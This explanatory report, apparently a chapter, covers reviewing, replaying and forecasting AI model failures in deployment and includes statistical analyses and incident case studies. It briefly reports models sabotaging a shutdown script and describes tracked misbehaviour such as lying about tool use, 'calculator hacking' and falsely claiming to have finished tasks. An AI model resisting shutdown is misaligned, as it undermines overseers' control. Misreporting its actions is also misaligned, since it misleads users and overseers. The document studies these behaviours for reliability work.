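A steady failure doesn't prove that a model has a goal, either. In tests that Graham and colleagues cite, reasoning models often sabotaged a script that was meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The prompt had asked the models to allow the shutdown and to finish their task, without saying which mattered more. When other researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. This change showed that ambiguity was the more likely cause, whereas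 rerunning the original prompt would only have confirmed how often the sabotage occurred.

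## Reviewing and reproducing individual failures in deployment

An operator who knows that a model fails on 20% of requests still has to find the failures, diagnose each one, and check that any repair has worked. All three tasks are harder when the model's decisions are unstable.

### How much traffic a reviewer has to read

Suppose a reviewer wants to catch 90% of failures, or 18 of the 20 expected in every 100 requests. The reviewer knows every input's failure probability, p, and reads the responses with the highest p first.

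- For A, the reviewer needs 18 of the 20 inputs that always fail, and so reads 18% of the traffic.
- For C, the 10 inputs that always fail supply 10 failures. The other 8 have to come from the unstable inputs, which fail half the time, so the reviewer reads 16 of those as well. The total is 26%.
- For B, every response has the same 20% chance of being a failure, so catching 90% of the failures means reading 90% of the traffic.

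With a fixed budget, the reviewer would catch these shares of the failures:

| Traffic read | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

Real reviewers do worse than this because nobody knows p exactly. They can partly compensate by looking at the responses. For example, a program that flags every deleted file works as well for B as for A.

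### How many replays it takes to see a failure again

After a complaint, an engineer usually reruns the request and watches for the failure. If it occurs with probability p on each run, the chance that n replays all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

replays, rounded up:

| p | Replays needed | Chance that a single replay is clean |
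|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 99% |

Inputs with a high p produce more of the complaints, so replaying a reported input is more likely to produce a failure than running a typical input. Half of C's failures come from inputs that always fail and half from inputs that fail half the time, so the first replay reproduces the failure 75% of the time. The chance is 100% for A and 20% for B. In general, it is μ + (1 − μ) × ICC, where μ is the failure rate.

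In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often reruns reproduce real failures. They collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0. A full rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and 41% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring, only 31% would have recurred all three times, so some failures must be more repeatable than others, as in model C.

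Most of the remaining reruns probably failed in a different way, because only 6.9% of the failed tasks succeeded in any of three attempts. The outcome "failed" was therefore much more repeatable than the particular mistake an engineer would be trying to study. (A language model judged whether two failures were the same. In a check of 72 of its judgments, people found five clear errors, all of them real reproductions that the judge had missed.)

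### Why a clean replay proves little

A model may still be at fault when its failure doesn't recur on replay. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Its effect depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were enabled, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 anyway, which was sensible because failing to reproduce the bug was only weak evidence that it was absent.

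A clean replay doesn't confirm a fix either. If a developer replayed one of B's failures without changing anything, it would appear fixed 80% of the time. After a change, 14 clean replays rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that p is still 0.2. Showing that p is below 0.01 takes 299 clean replays.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, so a single success on these tasks is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. They then compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer led to success within three attempts in 4.3% of cases, and having another agent criticize the answer did so in 3.7%. Simply rerunning the task worked more often, in 6.9% of cases.

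A rerun can give the correct answer even when the original problem remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the system could not extract the weather data from the web pages. One rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns, so an engineer who checked only the answer would have missed the problem.

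A fix can also break something else. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its prompt, model or tools change, because earlier evidence may no longer apply. If the system's decisions vary between runs, both versions need to be run repeatedly on the same inputs.

### What to log so that a replay is possible

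An engineer can only replay what somebody recorded. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that investigators need. For a replay, the most important items are:

- everything the model read, including standing instructions, user messages, web pages and tool results
- everything it produced, including reasoning and actions, with timestamps
- the exact model and system version, temperature and seed
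- each tool's version, its errors, and its state before, during and after the run, such as the contents of a shopping cart

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds the judge's input, instructions and decision, which are needed to check whether the "failure" was a labelling error. Some of this information can't be collected later. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that text an attacker planted may exist only before or during the run.

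Settings and seeds alone may not be enough to reproduce a failure, because the environment can also contain randomness. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without calling a model. Only 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset Python's random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

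In 25 of the 29 original mismatches, the printed expiry time of a login token differed. At least 24 of these runs still ended with the same database changes and test results, so the difference was harmless for recorded code. But a live agent would have read the different text and might have acted differently. In the other four mismatches, the printed output and test results matched, but the databases ended with different contents.

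The most reliable way to reproduce a model's decision is to record its output and play it back. Luan and colleagues did this up to the step where the failure occurred and ran the rest live, which raised the share of replays that reproduced the failure from 68% to 81%. The gain was 26 percentage points for replays that reused at least nine recorded steps, but most reused only two or three.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recorded outputs to test repairs to the software around a model. In one example, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, the model passes on the amount as a number of shares, and the tool sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's mistaken request to the repaired tool. Because every replay contains the same mistake, a single run shows whether the tool blocks it. This worked on all six incidents in the paper's benchmark, although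 these were small, simulated cases written together with their fixes. The method can confirm that a safeguard stops a recorded mistake, but not that the model has become less likely to make it.

Recordings can also help find the step that caused a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, reruns the rest many times, and repeats this from other points. The last step at which a new decision could still have prevented the failure is the likely cause. If an agent wrongly issues a refund, for example, the cause is usually the earlier decision to refund, not the command that sent the money. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes. The software also reports how often a replay matches the recorded actions, so users can check how closely it reproduced the run.

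Detailed logs contain private information. Anthropic's privacy controls protected users during the 2025 bugs but kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation or an agent does risky work. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, which may prevent a full investigation.

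### Clinical agents that write different orders for the same patient

Runs whose outcomes look the same in a log can involve quite different actions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Patient, Different Order* using MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patients' records and requests tests, medicines and referrals. They ran two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 tasks that can involve writing to the record. Each model attempted each task five times with identical inputs at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total.

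The researchers compared the orders themselves as well as the pass or fail verdicts. The rows below the first count only tasks on which the agent placed an order in at least one run:

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Tasks with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
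| Order placed in only some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Order sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

Some of the differences between runs would matter a great deal in a hospital. For one patient with a blood pressure of 118/77, Llama recorded "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third. In a task about magnesium, one run requested a gram of medication and another recorded an observation instead.

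The choice of address also mattered. When the researchers sent the same order to the benchmark's record server at two of these addresses, the server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The agents could not have noticed this, because the benchmark reports success for any request it can parse, without carrying out the order.

In 38 cases across the four columns, the agent's orders differed between runs but the verdict stayed the same. In 36 of these, the agent failed all five runs. In the other two, it passed all five and changed only the label beside an identical code, not what it actually ordered. So a reviewer who saw only the scores would mostly miss that the agent was failing in different ways, which matters because a missing referral and a wrong dose need different corrections.

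The percentages may not apply to stronger systems. Both models are small and ran in a compressed form, and a newer version of the benchmark removes the hand-written requests behind many of the errors. The 50 tasks also come from only five families, so they are not independent tests. The comparison would work with any agent whose actions are recorded.

### Voting over several runs

An operator can run each request five times and act on the majority decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the majority fails if at least three runs fail. At p = 0.3, this happens with probability

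10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16

At p = 0.7 the result is 0.84, and at p = 0.5 it stays at 0.5. Voting therefore makes the more likely outcome even more likely, right or wrong. It would cut B's failure rate from 20% to 5.8% but leave A's and C's at 20%.

In real tests, majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of a correct answer on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two older, small models on 198 difficult science questions, with 64 answers per question from each model. Majority voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively, because the most common answer to those questions was wrong. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses.

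Voting across repeated runs can't correct an error that every run makes. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically significant difference to the error rate for the group whose votes the models predicted least accurately.

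Reasoning has two opposite effects on voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on, which makes it harder for a vote to discard them. But the share of questions that a model got wrong at least about half the time fell from 37% to 14%, which left fewer questions on which a vote could go wrong.

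An agent that issues a refund in each of five runs would pay the customer five times, so the vote has to take place before the agent acts. There may also be no majority. With Llama at temperature 0.7, two runs of the same clinical task produced different sets of orders 78% of the time.

### Escalating disagreements

Instead of taking a vote, an operator can send a request to a person whenever the runs disagree. Pan and colleagues argue that passing a doubtful case to a person should count as reliable behaviour. If that person always decides correctly, the results are:

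| Model | Escalated, two runs | Failures left, two runs | Escalated, five runs | Failures left, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 32% | 4% | 67% | 0.03% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 19% | 10.6% |

For C, five runs identify nearly all the unstable inputs but miss the 10% of requests that always fail. Escalation nearly eliminates B's failures but sends two-thirds of the traffic to people. It does not reduce A's failures.

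Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. For one Llama model, a detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied. The low score follows largely from the definition, since repeated errors produce no disagreement to detect. But methods that don't rely on disagreement, such as using the model's own token probabilities, also did worse on repeated errors. In the models they tested, larger versions made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

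A second model may catch errors that a model repeats on every rerun. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. These models are old and the figure covers a single pair, so operators should measure the overlap for the models they use.

For agents, the comparison should cover the proposed actions. In the clinical study, comparing only pass or fail verdicts would have missed more than half of the tasks on which Llama's orders differed at temperature 0.7.

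### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding pushes each input's failure probability p towards 0 or 1, which makes an incident much easier to replay. If half of C's unstable inputs became certain failures and the other half certain successes, C would become identical to A. The reviewer would have to read 18% of the traffic instead of 26%, and one replay would reproduce any failure, but the failure rate would still be 20%.

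Replaying a request with greedy decoding reproduces the original output exactly only if the server also repeats the same arithmetic, for example by using batch-invariant kernels. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, identical greedy requests always got the same response when the server handled them one at a time, but sometimes got different responses when it was also handling other traffic.

Lowering the temperature can also make a model repeat the same error on every run. In ten of the clinical tasks, the agent had to record an observation such as a blood pressure. At temperature 0.05, Llama wrote an identical order in all five runs of each task and failed every time. At 0.7, its orders varied on all ten tasks and 28% of the runs passed. Retrying a failed request would therefore have had some chance of success at 0.7 and apparently very little at 0.05. Llama still passed more runs overall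 at the lower temperature (22% against 18%), partly because it did better on referrals.

### Rare failures that always repeat

Random failures are harder to review and reproduce, but testers can find them by repeating tests. Suppose two models each fail on 1 request in 10,000. One fails at random on any input, and the other fails on every input with a particular rare feature and on no others. A tester runs 1,000 typical inputs 100 times each, for 100,000 responses.

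The random model will almost certainly fail at least once, and the expected number of failures is 10. For the other model, the test can find the failure only if at least one of the 1,000 inputs has the rare feature, and the chance of that is under 10%. Running each input another 99 times doesn't raise that chance. The tester would need about 30,000 different inputs, run once each, for a 95% chance of including the feature.

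A bug in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, stayed hidden in a similar way in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the problem harder to reproduce internally, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The fault was in the software around the model, but no amount of rerunning ordinary sessions would have revealed it.

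A failure that a specific condition reliably triggers is the easiest kind to deal with once somebody has found the condition, because one replay reproduces it and a rule can often block it. Finding the condition is the hard part. A reviewer who reads only responses to inputs with a high known probability of failure will miss it, because nobody has yet seen the triggering input fail. Part of the review budget should therefore go to requests unlike any the developer has tested.

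## Forecasting and tracking the failure rate in deployment

A developer who can't predict individual failures may still be able to forecast how often they will happen, even for a model like B. The forecast's accuracy is limited by how closely the test matches the real product, and OpenAI has measured how close that match can be.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method. The team takes conversations that users had with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. A judge model labels the responses, and the share with a given label is the forecast. After release, the team applies the same judge to real traffic and compares the two rates. Unlike an engineer replaying an incident,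 the team doesn't need to reproduce a particular failure, only to predict the overall rate.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the model. The other nine include inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

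OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

Deployment Simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common more accurately than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods applied in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the results gave no basis for predicting a direction. The gap narrows when the comparison includes smaller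 changes, with Deployment Simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. The simplest forecast for GPT-5.4 is that every rate will stay where it was for GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. These are some of the results, in incidents per 100,000 responses:

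| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

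To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulator and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem, which it has since fixed, was that it generated the responses with different software.

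The comparison with the baseline depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the scoring rule gives them more weight. Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. Correcting that one number turned the forecasts' small average advantage over the baseline into a small disadvantage.

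Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of the simulated responses to replayed real conversations would have caught it before release. Models also rarely recognize the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model with live tools could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. When this model had access to the original run, the code and records of past tool calls, a third model could not distinguish real runs from simulated ones. OpenAI has since simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol.

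### Rates that move without a new model

A rate can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much each rate varied within one model's deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models, so an operator who sees a rate move can't assume that the model is responsible. Above the 75th percentile, however, the changes between models were larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

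Several things could explain the result. Users may have asked for different things from week to week. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and made other adjustments during each deployment. Some of the variation may also be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour with a rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear about three times a week on average, and could easily appear once in one week and five times in the next.

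Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, since these are more likely to resemble the traffic a new model will receive. An operator can also replay the same set of conversations at intervals. Because the requests don't change, a change in the failure rate must come from the model, the software around it, the judge or chance.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

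OpenAI does not expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A model that serves billions of requests could still produce thousands of such failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from the per-input failure probability, p, which they call the elicitation probability. They define three kinds of risk for a deployment with n queries:

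- Worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each query.

The last of these is:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If instead one query in a million always fails and the rest never do, a million randomly drawn queries have the same 63% chance of including one that fails. Only in the second case are there specific queries the operator could block, because in the first every query is equally likely to fail.

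Measuring p on 1,000 test queries would reveal the first model's risk, because every query has a small chance of failure. It would almost certainly miss the second model's bad queries, as it would any rare failure with a specific trigger.

Jones and colleagues found that real models often lie between these extremes, with the highest values of p rising predictably as the number of queries grows. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, fit a straight line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

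Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high p. They suggest tracking the highest p during a deployment to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

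Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. That is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful response. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample responses from it, and weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly, but it requires access to the model's weights.

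Angell and colleagues also show how much a single run can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. But the 74% figure is very sensitive to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would make 63% of the requests look unsafe even if every response were harmless.

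Ordinary rewording could change p enormously. For one request to Phi-4, it raised p from less than one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests in the 70% probably had other versions in the 30%. Real deployments will contain requests that no test covered in any wording.

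Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the straight-line forecast can miss failures caused by very rare prompts, which is a serious weakness. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line through the highest test scores then describes only the ordinary prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

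Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The idea is promising but works best when the developer already knows which kind of failure to train on. Developers can also search for dangerous prompts directly, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, such a search can find prompts that make a model fail without measuring how likely users are to enter them.

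### How many responses it takes to notice a change

Once a model is live, the operator wants to know whether its failure rate has changed. For two periods with rates r₁ and r₂, the number of independent responses needed in each period is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows what it takes to detect a rise by half:

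| Old rate | New rate | Responses per period |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.03% | 392,000 |

The number of failures matters more than the number of responses. With 39,000 responses, the operator expects 78 failures at the old rate and 117 at the new one. The difference of 39 is 2.8 times its standard deviation of about 14, which is just enough to detect the change.

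If every response comes from a fresh input, these numbers don't depend on how stable the model's decisions are. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% takes about 25,600 responses per period for each of models A, B and C, for the same reason that single runs could not distinguish them.

Errors by the judge can considerably increase the number of responses the operator needs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses, a rise in the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.3% looks like a rise from about 1.2% to 1.3%, and detecting it takes nearly 200,000 responses per period instead of 39,000. Replacing or updating the judge between periods could also make the failure rate appear to change when it hasn't.

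Tracking many failure rates at once makes false alarms likely. If 20 independent categories are each tested at the 5% level, each comparison has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no rate has changed. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but requires more responses to detect the same change.

### Rerunning a fixed test after an update

Stability matters as soon as the operator reuses inputs. Many developers rerun a fixed set of tests after each update. If the update has no effect, only the noise from rerunning remains, as in the earlier paired comparison of two versions of C. The standard deviation of the difference on 100 inputs is then √(2 × within-input variance / 100), or in percentage points:

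| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Change needed for significance at the 5% level | any | 11 | 6 |

If A goes from 20 failures to 21, something has certainly changed. The same result for B or C means nothing.

Repeating the test makes it more sensitive. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, using the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The noise from differences between problems was about a sixth of the noise from generating new answers. Averaging the results of five consecutive versions from each run raised the measured gap from a doubtful 1.7 standard errors to a clear 3.5.

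A fixed test still can't detect new failures on inputs outside it. If an update makes A fail on a further 1% of the requests users send, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 test inputs is among them. The score would then stay the same, and because A is perfectly repeatable, the developer might conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The rise in failures would eventually show up in live traffic.

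### When the same request keeps coming back

Live traffic is not made up entirely of fresh inputs. Many people ask the same question, and automated systems may send the same prompt all day. If each request occurs m times in a period, the variance of the failure rate is:

μ(1 − μ) / n × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The ICC (the share of the variance that lies between inputs) appears here because it is also the correlation between two responses to the same request. If A fails on a request once, it fails every time, so ten copies provide no more information than one. Ten responses from B are as informative as ten fresh requests. With 10,000 responses in total, the standard deviations of the failure rate, in percentage points, are:

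| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is different | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each request occurs 10 times | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Each request occurs 100 times | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

Repeatable failures therefore make the failure rate measured in deployment noisier, although they make results on a fixed test steadier. For a model with the same ICC as C (0.69), an operator whose requests each occur ten times would need about 281,000 responses per period, rather than 39,000, to distinguish a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3%.

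A single popular request can have the same effect. Suppose one prompt goes viral and makes up a tenth of A's traffic, while the remaining requests are all different from one another. A's failure rate rises to about 28% if A fails on that prompt, or falls to about 18% if A handles it correctly. An operator who treated the 10,000 responses as independent would take either result as overwhelming evidence that the model had changed.

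The formula applies when the popular requests differ from one period to the next. If the same requests return in the same proportions, most of the extra noise cancels out, as it does in a fixed test. To allow for repetition, the operator can group identical requests and calculate the margin of error from the group averages. Reworded versions of one request may need grouping too.

### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

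In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its responses worse. Anthropic's account shows how hard it can be to notice a change that affects only some requests.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and it peaked two days later at 16% of requests. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was the compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token.

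Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Its engineers give several reasons why their own tests did not settle the matter:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations did not capture the problems users were describing.
- The company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.
- Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random degradation.
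- The engineers had no clear way to connect complaints to particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, they did not immediately suspect the traffic change made that day.

The failures also clustered by user. Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while others noticed nothing. Treating messages as independent would make the margin of error too small, as it does with repeated requests.

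An overall failure rate is a poor way to detect this kind of fault. Anthropic did not publish failure rates, so for a rough calculation, assume that the wrong server doubled the rate from 20% to 40%. While the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.16 percentage points, and an operator would have needed nearly a million responses per period to detect the rise. At the fault's peak, when it affected 16% of requests, about 2,600 would have been enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would have taken only about 80 responses from each, whatever share of requests was affected. It therefore helps to record which server, platform and software version produced each response, and to track the failure rate for each one separately.

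Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. This matters because a test can't detect a fault if none of its requests pass through the faulty route, however many responses it collects.

Similar problems returned in spring 2026, when three changes to Claude Code, including the one that kept clearing old reasoning, affected different parts of the traffic at different times. According to Anthropic, the combined effect again looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Another change, an instruction to keep responses short, passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic released it on April 16. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set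 of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on April 20. If that means 3 percentage points, the drop is smaller than the standard deviation of the difference between two runs of model C on 100 inputs, so a test of that size would probably have missed it.
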